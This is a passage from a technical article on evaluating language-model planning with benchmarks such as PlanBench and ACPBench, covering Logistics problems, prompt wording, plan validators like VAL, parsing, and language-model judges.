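One of PlanBench's plan-checking questions depends on the same gap in the rule for airplanes. A package and an airplane are both at location_1_0, and the package has to get to location_0_0. The proposed plan loads the package and then unloads it at location_0_0, without a flight in between. According to the stored answer, the second step is impossible because the airplane isn't at location_0_0. Under the English rules, however, the step is allowed but leaves the package at location_1_0, so the plan fails because it misses the goal. A model that gave this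 explanation would be following its instructions but wouldn't match the stored answer. Most people would probably give the stored answer, but they would be relying on common sense about airplanes, which the formal rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

### What notation, wording and examples change

Bohnet and colleagues compared PDDL and English versions of the same Logistics problems. With one solved example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 43% in PDDL and 48% in English. Judging by percentages elsewhere in their paper, the test sets had about 300 problems, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

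Their prompts don't explain the actions. Even the PDDL version leaves out the domain file, so the model has to work out the rules from the solved examples or already know them. PlanBench prompts do state the rules, so the two benchmarks measure somewhat different things even when the problems are alike.

On Logistics, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved steadily with more examples, while GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got slightly worse. On problems with one or two packages, going from one example to 30 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 35% to 56% and lowered Flash's from 18% to 13%.

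The choice of example mattered as much as the number of examples. When the single example had three to five packages instead of one or two, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 58% of the same small problems, slightly more than it did with 30 small examples. This is probably because a small example may not show every action. If its only package stays within one city, the plan contains no airplane actions, and the prompt doesn't explain them anywhere else.

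Wording can change which model looks better. On PlanBench's English prompts for Blocksworld, GPT-4 Turbo solved 49% of the problems with three blocks and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30%. Gemini solved 60% when it got the same problems in PDDL. On Bohnet and colleagues' own Blocksworld problems, which have up to seven blocks, Gemini solved 35% with one example and GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none. The team also found that Gemini did better when the prompt ended with "Your plan as plain text without formatting" instead of "My plan is as follows." They concluded that careful wording matters more when a prompt has one example than when it has several.

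These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive. But input format also mattered in travel planning. In *Can LLMs Truly Plan?*, Jung, Lim and colleagues tested leading models on 204 scenarios. Writing the constraints in mathematical form improved accuracy for most models, while the choice of human language made little difference.

### PlanBench's eight kinds of question

PlanBench's basic task is to write any valid plan. The second task is to write the plan whose actions take the least total time. In Logistics, this isn't always the plan with the fewest actions, because loading or unloading takes one minute, a drive two and a flight five.

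Suppose a truck and the only airplane are at the airport of city A. One package has to go from a house in A to the airport of city B, and another has to go the opposite way. If the truck fetches the first package before the airplane leaves, the deliveries take three drives and two flights. If the airplane brings the second package first, the truck can swap the two packages at the house, and the deliveries take two drives and three flights. Both plans have 13 actions, but the first takes 24 minutes and the second takes 27.

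The solved example in PlanBench's printed prompt gives the wrong total time for its plan. The plan's four actions (one loading, one unloading and two flights) take 12 minutes, but the prompt gives the total as 4, which is the number of actions. A model that learned from this example would ignore how long each action takes.

In the plan-checking task, the model has to decide whether a plan works. If it doesn't, the model must name the first impossible action and a precondition that fails, or a part of the goal that the plan misses. In another task, the model is given a starting state and a series of actions and has to work out the resulting state. In the printed Logistics question, the only action is to load a package into an airplane. The stored answer has 18 facts, but 13 of them, such as which city a location is in, can never change.

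In replanning questions, an unexpected change interrupts a plan partway through. In Logistics, a package that was in a vehicle turns up at a random location other than its destination, and the model has to plan from there. The printed question has only two locations, so the package can only go back to where it started, and the correct new plan is identical to the old one. The same is true of the solved example, so a model can pass by copying the old plan.

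Two other tasks deliberately involve copying. One tests whether a model can reuse a plan. The example shows how to load a package, fly it to another city and unload it. The new goal is to have the package in the airplane at the destination airport, which the first two actions of the old plan achieve. The other task repeats the example's problem but rewords the goal by reordering, adding or removing facts. The printed Logistics prompt for reordering has only one goal fact, so there is nothing to reorder.

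The eighth task, mentioned in the previous section, is to extend a pattern to a larger problem.

PlanBench's published results cover only Blocksworld. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 34% of the problems, found an optimal plan for 33%, and extended the pattern correctly in 28%. It did better at checking plans (59%), replanning (48%) and reusing plans (65%). When the goal was only reordered, GPT-4 scored 77% and InstructGPT-3, an older model that wrote valid plans for 7% of the problems, scored 78%. The answer was already in the prompt, so this task evidently measures copying much more than planning.

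GPT-4 predicted the resulting state correctly in only 32% of cases, slightly less often than it wrote a valid plan. In a printed example, it had to describe the blocks after the hand lifted a yellow block off an orange one. It got six facts right but added that the blue block was clear, even though the red block was still on top of it. One wrong fact was enough to fail the question, but this was a real mistake rather than a formatting problem.

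### Testing the steps of planning separately

A failed plan doesn't show which part of planning the model got wrong, so Kokel and colleagues split planning into seven smaller tasks and wrote yes/no and multiple-choice questions for each. Their benchmark, ACPBench, covers 13 domains, including Logistics, and they tested 22 language models plus OpenAI's o1 reasoning models.

With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o scored 89% at picking an action that is possible in a given state and 90% at predicting an action's effects, but only 54% at judging whole plans. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 95%, 96% and 63% on the same three tasks.

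Results for Logistics alone are similar. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 8 of 10 questions about possible actions, all 10 about effects, and 4 of 10 about whole plans. With the ProRAC method, in which the model updates the state one action at a time, GPT-4o judged 8 of 10 plans correctly. This suggests that it could apply the rules but lost track of the state over a long plan. The smaller GPT-4o mini judged 2 of 10 plans correctly with or without the method.

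Multiple-choice questions give a model a shortlist of answers that a planner wouldn't have. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore uses open questions. It also adds an eighth task, choosing the next action. The set has 1,040 questions, ten for each task in each domain.

The table uses the two-city problem from the first section, in which only p2 has to move. The scores are averages over all 13 domains.

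| Task | Example in Logistics | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | ten actions, including loading p0 into t0 | 25% | 44% |
| Give an action's effects | loading p1 into t1: p1 is now in t1 and no longer at l1-0 | 78% | 89% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | t0 is at l1-1 | 32% | 66% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | loading p2 into a0 at l1-1 | 1% | 12% |
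| Find the first impossible action in a plan | loading p2 into an airplane while p2 is still in t1 | 62% | 26% |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | t0 drives away and comes back | 54% | 46% |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true on the way | p2 is in t1 | 29% | 56% |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | drive t1 to l1-1 | 55% | 80% |

Most of the 15 models did poorly. On questions other than those about effects, only 6 of the 77 scores for the 11 larger models were above 65%. None of the four smaller models scored above 2% at listing the possible actions.

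These scores don't match how hard the tasks are to compute. A simple program can list the possible actions by checking each one's preconditions, while choosing an action on a shortest path to the goal is PSPACE-hard in general. Yet o1-preview scored almost twice as high on choosing such an action as on listing the possible ones.

### Writing plans without mastering the steps

To write a valid plan, a model needs only one suitable action at a time. It never has to list the alternatives or name something impossible. In Logistics, the model can find the next action in most situations by following the routine of truck, airplane, truck, and it can ignore every object that isn't involved in the current delivery. A model could therefore write correct plans and still fail many of these questions.

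Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small IBM model, on ACPBench questions from eight domains, including Logistics and Blocksworld. Its average on multiple-choice questions from those domains rose from about 20% to 93%. On PlanBench's plan-writing task, its score (reported without a unit) rose from 24 to 44 for Blocksworld but only from 14 to 15 for Logistics. Training on questions about single steps evidently didn't teach it to combine those steps into a delivery plan.

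Newer models write plans much better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench data sets, including Logistics, without help from a planner. The ACPBench Hard scores come from older models, so the two results together don't show that models that plan well fail the basics. Showing that would require testing the same model on both benchmarks.

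*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that language models have two distinct planning abilities. It tests 11 smaller models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on the ACPBench Hard questions. The models answer directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or inside an agent program that lets them write each state to a file.

### Hard to answer or hard to format?

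Low scores on open questions could partly reflect strict answer formats. Kokel and colleagues tried to prevent this by including two solved examples in each prompt and using a parser that skips unexpected text. They report very few parsing errors, so the models mostly gave answers in the right form.

The scoring is stricter than the parsing, because a list of possible actions earns credit only if it is complete and contains nothing extra. A model that judged each of ten actions correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 35% of the time. When the team gave partial credit to incomplete lists with no invented actions, the score rose from 44% to 57% for o1-preview and from 10% to 38% for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model. Strict scoring therefore explains part of the low scores, but even the best model still made many mistakes.

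In the two-city Logistics problem, four of the ten possible actions are drives or flights from a place to itself, which the 1998 rules allow. If the stored answers follow those rules literally, a model that lists only the six actions that change something gets no credit.

The clearest formatting problem is in the task of finding a plan's first impossible action, where o1-preview scored 26% and the smaller o1-mini scored 78%. The answer is the action's position counted from zero, so the fifth action is number 4. In 86% of its wrong answers, o1-preview was off by exactly one, and accepting those answers would raise its score to about 90%. It had usually found the right part of the plan, but a misunderstanding about where to start counting can't explain all the off-by-one errors, because some were too high and others too low.

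Other rules may have hurt reasoning models in particular. The team limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although o1-preview had averaged about 5,700 on the earlier multiple-choice questions. The parser also took the first answer it found, which might not be the model's final one. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored only 5% at listing possible actions, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length first, scored 21%. This gap probably doesn't reflect ability alone. For the GPT OSS models, the team raised the limit to 4,000 tokens and saw no improvement.

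The English descriptions leave many preconditions unstated. When the team added the PDDL files, DeepSeek V3's average score rose from 39% to 47%, and its score for listing possible actions rose from 21% to 32%. The gain may come from the formal notation being easier for the model, but the PDDL also contains rules that the English lacks.

Recent results from outside Logistics suggest that an open format doesn't greatly hinder a strong model. *PetriBench* (2026) tests models on changing states at three levels of difficulty. In two sets of results, weak models score around 50%, as they would by guessing on yes/no questions. In a third, they score close to zero, which suggests that guessing doesn't work there. On the hardest questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% and 92% in the first two sets and 86% in the third, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored 51%, 52% and 0%.

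## Grading a plan

Anyone can check a proposed plan for a Logistics problem against the rules, the starting state and the goal. A problem can have more than one correct plan, and the "ground_truth_plan" column in the Hugging Face copy of PlanBench's data holds only one for each problem. A grader should therefore execute the model's plan instead of comparing it with the stored one.

### Executing the plan

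A validator needs the domain file, the problem file and the plan. Its algorithm is short:

```
state = the starting facts
for each action in the plan:
    if any precondition is missing from state: reject the plan
    remove the action's delete list from state
    put the action's add list into state
if every goal fact is in state: accept the plan
otherwise: reject the plan
```

The validator checks each action once and does no search, so checking a long plan is easy even when finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

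PlanBench, Bohnet and colleagues, and Corrêa and colleagues all use a validator called VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). VAL can also handle continuously changing quantities, such as a spacecraft's battery charge, and actions that take time, but Logistics has neither.

The validator applies an action's delete list before its add list, and this order matters. The 1998 rules allow a truck to drive from l1-0 to l1-0, which puts the same fact on both lists. Because the validator adds the fact back after deleting it, the truck stays at l1-0. In the opposite order, the truck would have no location, and every later action with that truck would fail.

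The goal test is also easy to get wrong. The validator only has to check that the goal facts hold in the final state, because a Logistics goal usually leaves the vehicles' final positions open. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes VAL as checking whether the final state "matches the goal state," which would be too strict if taken literally.

Take the two-city problem c2-s2-p3-a2, where only p2 has to move, and suppose a model loads p2 into the airplane while it is still in the truck. The validator would work through the plan like this:

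| Step | Action | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive-truck t1 l1-0 l1-1 c1 | t1 at l1-0 | t1 at l1-1 |
| 2 | load-truck p2 t1 l1-1 | p2 at l1-1 | p2 in t1 |
| 3 | drive-truck t1 l1-1 l1-0 c1 | t1 at l1-1 | t1 at l1-0 |
| 4 | fly-airplane a0 l0-0 l1-0 | a0 at l0-0 | a0 at l1-0 |
| 5 | load-airplane p2 a0 l1-0 | rejected: "p2 at l1-0" is not in the state | |
| 6 | fly-airplane a0 l1-0 l0-0 | not checked | |
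| 7 | unload-airplane p2 a0 l0-0 | not checked | |

At step 5 the state contains "p2 in t1" but no fact of the form "p2 at ...", because step 2 deleted that fact, even though the truck, the package and the airplane are all at the same airport in the everyday sense. The validator stops at step 5 because the rules don't define what happens after an impossible action. If it skipped the step and continued, it would report another error at step 7, where p2 isn't in the airplane, although the model made only one mistake.

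By default, VAL reports only that such a plan has failed. A more detailed setting also identifies the action that failed, and a further one gives repair advice. Here, the advice would be to make "p2 at l1-0" true. Howey and colleagues point out that this advice includes the missing condition but not the action that would achieve it. The planner or its user still has to work out that the truck should unload p2 between steps 3 and 5.

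### Errors in the validators

If one program determines every score, a bug in it could affect them all. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in VAL and in a second validator, INVAL. VAL could accept an invalid plan because it sometimes confused two different facts. If an action required P to hold for the objects OA and OB, VAL counted the requirement as met when P held for O and AOB. It evidently joined the names together, since both pairs spell OAOB. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions.

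Their own validator comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The proof doesn't cover the part of the program that reads the files, so that part could still contain a mistake. The proof also relies on the formal definition of a valid plan being right. That definition is about 50 lines, short enough for a person to read, while the comparable code in VAL is 224 lines.

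These bugs are unlikely to affect Logistics scores. Every Logistics action has preconditions, and in names like p1, t0 and l1-0 the only letter comes first, so joining two different lists of names can't produce the same text. The same is true of names that are random strings of equal length. Abdulaziz and Lammich ran all three validators on competition problems, and each accepted 406 Logistics plans. VAL took at most about 0.05 seconds per Logistics plan. It crashed on 111 of the competition problems, so researchers should distinguish a rejected plan from a validator crash.

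### Why the reference plan is not an answer key

A grader that compared plans word for word would reject some valid plans, as a sample answer in PlanBench shows. In this Blocksworld problem, a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The reference plan has four steps: take the yellow block off the orange one, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4's plan has six because it also moves the red block from the blue one to the table. Valmeekam and colleagues correctly mark GPT-4's answer as a success, because the task was to find any valid plan.

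Comparing the final states wouldn't have worked either. The red block ends on the blue one in the reference plan and on the table in GPT-4's. The goal doesn't specify the red block's position, so both final states are acceptable.

In Logistics, even plans of the same length can differ in many ways, because trucks in different cities don't have to wait for each other. One example is the PlanBench problem from the section on difficulty whose shortest plan has 12 actions. Truck t1 takes one package to its city's airport, which needs three actions. In the other city, truck t0 brings a package to the airport and returns with another that an airplane has flown in. This part needs nine actions.

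The nine actions can occur in 30 different orders. Truck t1's three actions must happen in a fixed order, but nothing else depends on them, so they can fit among the other nine in 220 ways. Either of two airplanes can make the flight. The problem therefore has 30 × 220 × 2 = 13,200 shortest plans, and PlanBench stores one of them. A model that picked a shortest plan at random would almost never match the stored one.

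A comparison that ignored the order of the actions would reject half of these plans for using the other airplane, and it would accept the reference plan's actions in an impossible order.

Comparing a plan with a stored answer is safe when only one answer is right. Some everyday planning tests are meant to work this way, but the stored answer may still depend on an unstated convention. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa and colleagues inspected problems from Natural Plan, a Google benchmark for scheduling meetings and trips. Some of the calendar problems had several suitable times but only one stored answer. In the trip problems, a day of travel counts as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure, so their answers didn't match. Logistics tasks avoid such disputes because their rules are complete and a program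 can apply them.

### Grading for the shortest plan

For its cost-optimal task, PlanBench first checks that a plan is valid and then compares its cost with the lowest possible cost. The grader needs only the lowest cost, not a reference plan. But finding the lowest cost is much harder than checking a plan, because a planner has to establish that no valid plan has a lower cost.

Many planners give no such guarantee. For example, the 21-action Fast Downward plan in Bohnet and colleagues' Logistics prompt can be shortened to 19 actions, as shown in the first section. A count by hand shows that 19 is the minimum. Packages p1 and p2 start in city 0, and p0 starts in city 1. The goal is to have p0 and p1 at the airport of city 2 and p2 at an ordinary location in city 1.

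| Kind of action | Printed plan | Minimum | Reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| loading and unloading | 12 | 12 | each package has to use one truck and one airplane |
| drives | 4 | 4 | t0 has to fetch p1 and return to the airport; t1 has to take p0 to the airport and p2 back |
| flights | 5 | 3 | an airplane has to land in city 0, in city 1 and in city 2 |
| total | 21 | 19 | |

All three landings are necessary. No airplane starts in city 0, so one has to fly in to pick up p1 and p2. An airplane also has to land in city 1 to deliver p2, and one has to land in city 2 to deliver p0 and p1. These landings are in different cities, so a single flight can't account for two of them.

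The single-airplane route from the first section consists of exactly these three flights. The printed plan brings in a second airplane from city 3 and sends the first one to city 2 twice.

A grader that treated 21 actions as the minimum would give full credit to a 21-action plan that wastes two flights. If it required exactly 21 actions, it would also reject a correct 19-action plan. Accepting any correct plan of up to 21 actions would fix the second mistake, but the test would then measure whether a model does at least as well as that run of the planner.

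Bohnet and colleagues describe the Fast Downward plans they used for training as optimal. They may have run the planner differently for those plans, but the printed example is a reason to check. Fast Downward is a collection of search methods. Some guarantee the shortest plan, while others stop at the first plan they find or improve it for a limited time. A study that reports optimality should therefore give the planner's setting as well as its name.

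A grader can sometimes confirm that a plan is optimal without running a planner. The table above gives a lower limit of 19 actions, so any valid plan with 19 actions is optimal. A program can calculate this limit for any Logistics problem by counting the necessary loadings, unloadings and trips. If the model's plan is longer than the limit, the grader can't tell from the count alone whether it is optimal. The plan may be wasteful, or the deliveries may form one of the circles that force a vehicle to visit some place twice.

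Most studies avoid the problem by accepting any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues count solved problems as their main result and treat plan length separately. They warn that the longest plans found by their comparison planner, LAMA, may not be optimal. Their chart of plan lengths sorts each model's solved problems separately, from shortest plan to longest. It shows that models can write valid plans of more than 500 steps, but not which model found the shorter plan for a particular problem. To compare efficiency, a researcher would have to look at problems that both models solved.

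### Getting the plan out of the answer

A validator takes plans in PDDL, but a language model may write anything, so a parser must first convert the model's output. Bohnet and colleagues turn English plans back into PDDL with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text.

Small differences in wording can affect the grade. In Bohnet and colleagues' templates, a package is unloaded from a truck "in" a location but from an airplane "at" a location. If the parser's pattern for trucks accepted only "in", a model that wrote "unload p2 from truck t1 at l1-0" would lose the point because of the preposition. A good parser accepts both, since the choice doesn't reflect planning ability.

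Missing information is harder to handle. In PDDL, driving a truck requires the name of the city, and unloading a package requires the name of the location. If a model writes "drive t1 from l1-0 to l1-1", the parser can safely add the city, because each location belongs to only one city. But if the model writes "unload p2 from t1", the parser can add the location only by tracking the truck's position. Doing this takes over part of the model's job and hides any mistake the model would have made about where the truck is.

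Some researchers have used a second language model as the parser. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, which didn't always follow formatting instructions. They used the smaller GPT-4o mini to translate its plans into PDDL, then removed stray symbols with a short program before checking the plans.

This is a reasonable way to avoid failing a good plan for its layout, but a translator that understands the task can also change the plan. Given the faulty seven-step plan above, it might add the missing unloading step because the plan obviously needs one, and the validator would then accept a plan that o1-preview never wrote. It might also drop a line from a correct plan. Researchers can guard against both errors by comparing the number of actions before and after translation and having a person read a sample.

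A grader needs a rule for empty answers. In Logistics, an empty plan is correct if every package is already in place, but a parser that treats "no actions found" as a failure would mark it wrong. A blank answer may also mean that the model gave up. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, and in 19% of cases it returned a dot or a marker for an empty plan, with no explanation. They counted these answers as wrong because an empty plan means that the goal is already satisfied, not that no plan exists.

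### Beyond pass or fail

One wrong action makes a whole plan invalid, so the pass rate falls quickly as plans get longer. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 80% of 22-step plans but fewer than 1% of 500-step plans. Two models that differ only slightly in reliability per step could have very different scores, so some researchers also record how a plan failed.

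Bohnet and colleagues sort failed plans into three categories: those that break a rule by including an action whose preconditions don't hold, those that follow every rule but miss the goal, and those that include an action that doesn't exist in the domain. The table gives their results for a small Gemini model after training on Logistics plans. Both columns are for tests on 500 problems with three to five packages.

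| Result | Trained on problems with 3–5 packages | Trained on problems with 1–2 packages |
|---|---|---|
| valid plan | 317 | 54 |
| breaks a rule | 57 | 180 |
| follows the rules but misses the goal | 125 | 237 |
| uses an action that doesn't exist | 1 | 29 |

In the first column, about two thirds of the failed plans used only legal actions but did not complete the deliveries. The model had mostly learned what it was allowed to do. In the second column, where it faced more packages than it had seen in training, all three kinds of failure became more common. Invented actions came from training, since Bohnet and colleagues saw none in Logistics when they only put examples in the prompt.

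The categories are still broad. A plan that misses the goal may have left a package in an airplane at the right airport or ignored the package altogether. A model trained on one or two packages might well deliver two and then stop, but confirming this would require a count of delivered packages, which the table doesn't include.

Such a count must exclude packages that were already in place. In c2-s2-p3-a2, two of the three packages start at their destinations, so an empty plan satisfies two thirds of the goal. A fairer measure would credit those two only if the plan moved them and brought them back, and would subtract credit if it left them elsewhere.

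A researcher can also record the step at which a plan first breaks a rule. Bohnet and colleagues gave a model larger Blocksworld problems than it had trained on and found that most of the plans that broke a rule did so early. They report the same tendency in Logistics and suggest that unfamiliar, difficult problems overwhelm the model from the start.

That may be right, but early failures would be more common even if every step were equally risky, because a plan can have only one first failure. If each step had a 5% chance of failing, five plans in 100 would fail at step 1 but only about three at step 10, since many would have failed before getting there. Short plans also have no later steps to fail at. Dividing the number of failures at each step by the number of plans that were still valid when they reached it would show whether the early steps are harder.

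The rules of the domain can also produce patterns that look like habits of the model. Bohnet and colleagues noticed that in Blocksworld, failures in stacking and failures in unstacking never occurred at the same step number. The rules require this, because the robot hand starts empty and can hold only one block, so any legal plan picks up a block at every odd step and puts one down at every even step. Bohnet and colleagues instead concluded that the model had learned to associate certain actions with certain steps, and they found the same association in its training data. Logistics plans don't have to alternate between picking up and putting down, because a truck can load several packages in a row.

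Researchers can also send error reports back to the model so that it can try again. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues got better results from o1 models by combining them with a validator. Every plan that such a system accepts is valid, because the validator has checked it. However, the score measures the model and the validator together and depends on how many attempts the researchers allow, so it isn't comparable with the score of a model that has to write its plan in one attempt.

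### A language model as the judge

Some studies ask a language model, instead of a validator, whether the plan is right. La Malfa and colleagues did this when they tested a system in which a language model writes the PDDL files and a conventional planner solves them. For comparison, they also gave the problems to the same models without the planner. The answers and reference plans were in English, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer corresponded to the reference.

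The reported scores are averages over three runs of 50 problems. Without the planner, GPT-5.4 scored 49.3% on Logistics and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.8%. With the planner, they scored 100% and 97.5%.

To test the judge's consistency, the team had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The Logistics score for GPT-5.4 without the planner varied by 10 points between the highest and lowest pass, so the judge graded at least five of the 50 answers inconsistently. On another task, planning a day of meetings, the range was 12 points.

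La Malfa and colleagues report the 49.3% with a margin of 2.4 points for the spread between runs. Three scores with a range of 10 points must have a standard deviation of at least 4.1, so repeated grading alone produced more spread than the main experiment showed. A score near 50% on 150 answers also has a sampling error of about eight points in either direction.

A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time, so consistent grading isn't necessarily accurate. With the planner, GPT-5.4's Logistics score was the same in all three passes, but a judge that accepted every answer would also have given identical scores each time. The more important question is how often GPT-5-mini rejected valid plans and accepted invalid ones.

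Both mistakes are plausible. If the judge applies "corresponds to the reference" literally, it will reject a valid plan that uses another airplane or a different order of steps. If it checks only for a general resemblance, it may overlook a missing unloading step. To avoid both mistakes, it would have to simulate the plan step by step, which is the kind of task the test is meant to measure. Earlier models were poor at this, as GPT-4o's plan-checking scores showed.

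The effect on the score can be large. Let v be the share of plans that are really valid, a the share of valid plans that the judge accepts, and b the share of invalid plans that it accepts. Then

score = v × a + (1 − v) × b

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of valid plans and 5% of invalid ones, because it prefers plans that look like the reference. A score of 49.3% would then mean that about 81% of the plans were valid. If it accepts 95% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones, the same score would mean that about 39% were valid. These rates are invented, but converting the score into a share of valid plans requires the real ones.

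The grading may also have favored the planner's plans. PlanBench's reference plans come from Fast Downward, one of the planners that La Malfa and colleagues' system can use, so the system's plans may resemble the references in action order and choice of vehicles, which would make them easy to accept. GPT-5.4's own plans could be valid and look quite different. This resemblance could account for some of the 51-point gap between GPT-5.4 with and without the planner. A high score for the combined system is still plausible, because the planner guarantees a valid plan for the PDDL files it receives.

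La Malfa and colleagues call it difficult and possibly ill-posed to have a language model judge plans, and they warn that a judge may be unable to solve the task itself unless it is known to be better than the model it grades. Without the planner, their judge, GPT-5-mini, averaged 76.6% on the four PlanBench tasks, which would make it a better planner than GPT-5.4 (about 28%) but a worse one than Gemini 3 Flash (97%). It is hard to check from these scores whether the judge is better than the models it grades, because the scores come from its own verdicts, including those on its own plans.

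It is also odd that a small model beat GPT-5.4, a newer and larger model from the same company, by almost 50 points. GPT-5.4 may have spent less time reasoning before it answered, or it may have written its plans in a form that was harder for the judge to match to the reference. A validator could help separate these explanations by checking whether GPT-5.4's plans were wrong.

The 47-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 on Logistics is too large to be explained by random changes in the judge's verdicts. The judge, GPT-5-mini, clearly accepted Gemini's answers far more often. This does not show that GPT-5.4 can solve only half of the problems, and nothing can be concluded from the difference between Gemini's 96.8% and its 97.5% with the planner. Gemini's 96.8% can't be the average of three runs of 50, because 145 correct answers out of 150 would give 96.7% and 146 would give 97.3%.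 Its figures evidently come from a different number of runs or problems.

A language-model judge makes more sense for trip planning and other tasks that have no formal rules. For Logistics, the rules are available, and La Malfa and colleagues' system already uses VAL to find errors in its PDDL files. They suggest asking models for answers in a fixed format that a program can test. For the Logistics answers, this would take only a parser and a few seconds of computing time. Even if they kept the judge to compare Logistics with the other tasks, running VAL on the same answers would show how often the judge accepts invalid plans and how often it rejects valid ones.

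## How scores vary with model, problem size and test settings

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 14% of 200 Logistics problems. A year later, the reasoning model o1-preview reached 94% on a set of the same size. But in some tests from 2025 and 2026, newer models solved only about half of the problems. The tests differ in problem size, prompt and grading, and these differences can affect scores as much as the choice of model.

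### Scores since 2023

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 each problem once and checked its plans with VAL. When the prompt was in English, GPT-4 solved 28 of the 200 problems with one solved example and 15 without it. When the prompt was in PDDL, it solved 28 with an example and 11 without. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved at most one problem in any setting.

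Two later studies use other sets of problems. *PEA* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models on all 285 of PlanBench's Logistics problems. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 problems from its own collection, which contains problems with 1 to 40 objects.

| Study | Model | Problems | Prompt | Grader | Valid plans |
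|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 200 | English, one example | VAL | 14% |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024 | o1-preview | 200 | no example | validator, after GPT-4o mini translated the plans | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 285 | English, one example | PlanBench's validator | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | o1 | 285 | English, one example | PlanBench's validator | 57% |
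| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 | English | formal planning tools | 22% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 100 | English | formal planning tools | 42% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Claude 4.6 | 100 | English | formal planning tools | 56% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | English | formal planning tools | 57% |

The table leaves out the scores of 49.3% for GPT-5.4 and 96.8% for Gemini 3 Flash in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, because a language model graded those plans. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5 or 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or 6.2 Astra, or Gemini 4, so their scores don't cover the strongest current models.

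o1 scored 57%, 37 points below o1-preview, which is surprising because o1 is the full version of that model. The gap is far too large to be chance. Formatting may explain part of it, since a stricter parser would probably have rejected some of the o1-preview plans that GPT-4o mini translated. The two studies also used different sets of problems, and only Wang and colleagues included a solved example. Running both graders on the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from grading.

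Two of the studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 10% on PlanBench's problems and 22% on those of Jiang and colleagues, so the newer set was apparently easier for it. Yet GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, solved only 42% of the newer set. A mix of very small and very large problems could explain both results, if GPT-4o solved some of the small ones and GPT-5.2 failed on many of the large ones. Comparing accuracy across problem sizes would test this explanation.

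Jiang and colleagues define their success rate as a share of the answers that a program could parse. Their exact scores, such as 42.3% and 56.1%, can't be counts out of 100, but they fit this definition, since 41 of 97 is 42.3% and 55 of 98 is 56.1%. If the scores arose this way, unreadable answers were excluded instead of counted as failures. This would change the scores here by only a point or two, but it would have a much larger effect for a model that often ignored the format.

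The best evidence on how much models have improved since GPT-4 is from other planning domains. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems, many of them far larger than PlanBench's. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of the three conventional planners solved 234.

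Of the eight domains, Transport is the most similar to Logistics: trucks deliver packages along a network of roads. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of the 45 Transport problems, and the best planners solved 33. The gap was much larger in other domains. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 problems and the leading planner solved 23. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and images, Gemini solved only 16 and the leading planner solved 31. A high score in one domain therefore does not reliably predict the score in another.

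### Accuracy and problem size

Bohnet and colleagues tested prompted models separately on small and large Logistics problems. The table gives the share that each model solved.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | 1–2 packages | 3–5 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | one small problem | 35.3% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 small problems | 56.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | one large problem | 57.6% | 7.0% |
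| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 large problems | 62.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | one small problem | 18.3% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 large problems | 19.7% | 1.3% |

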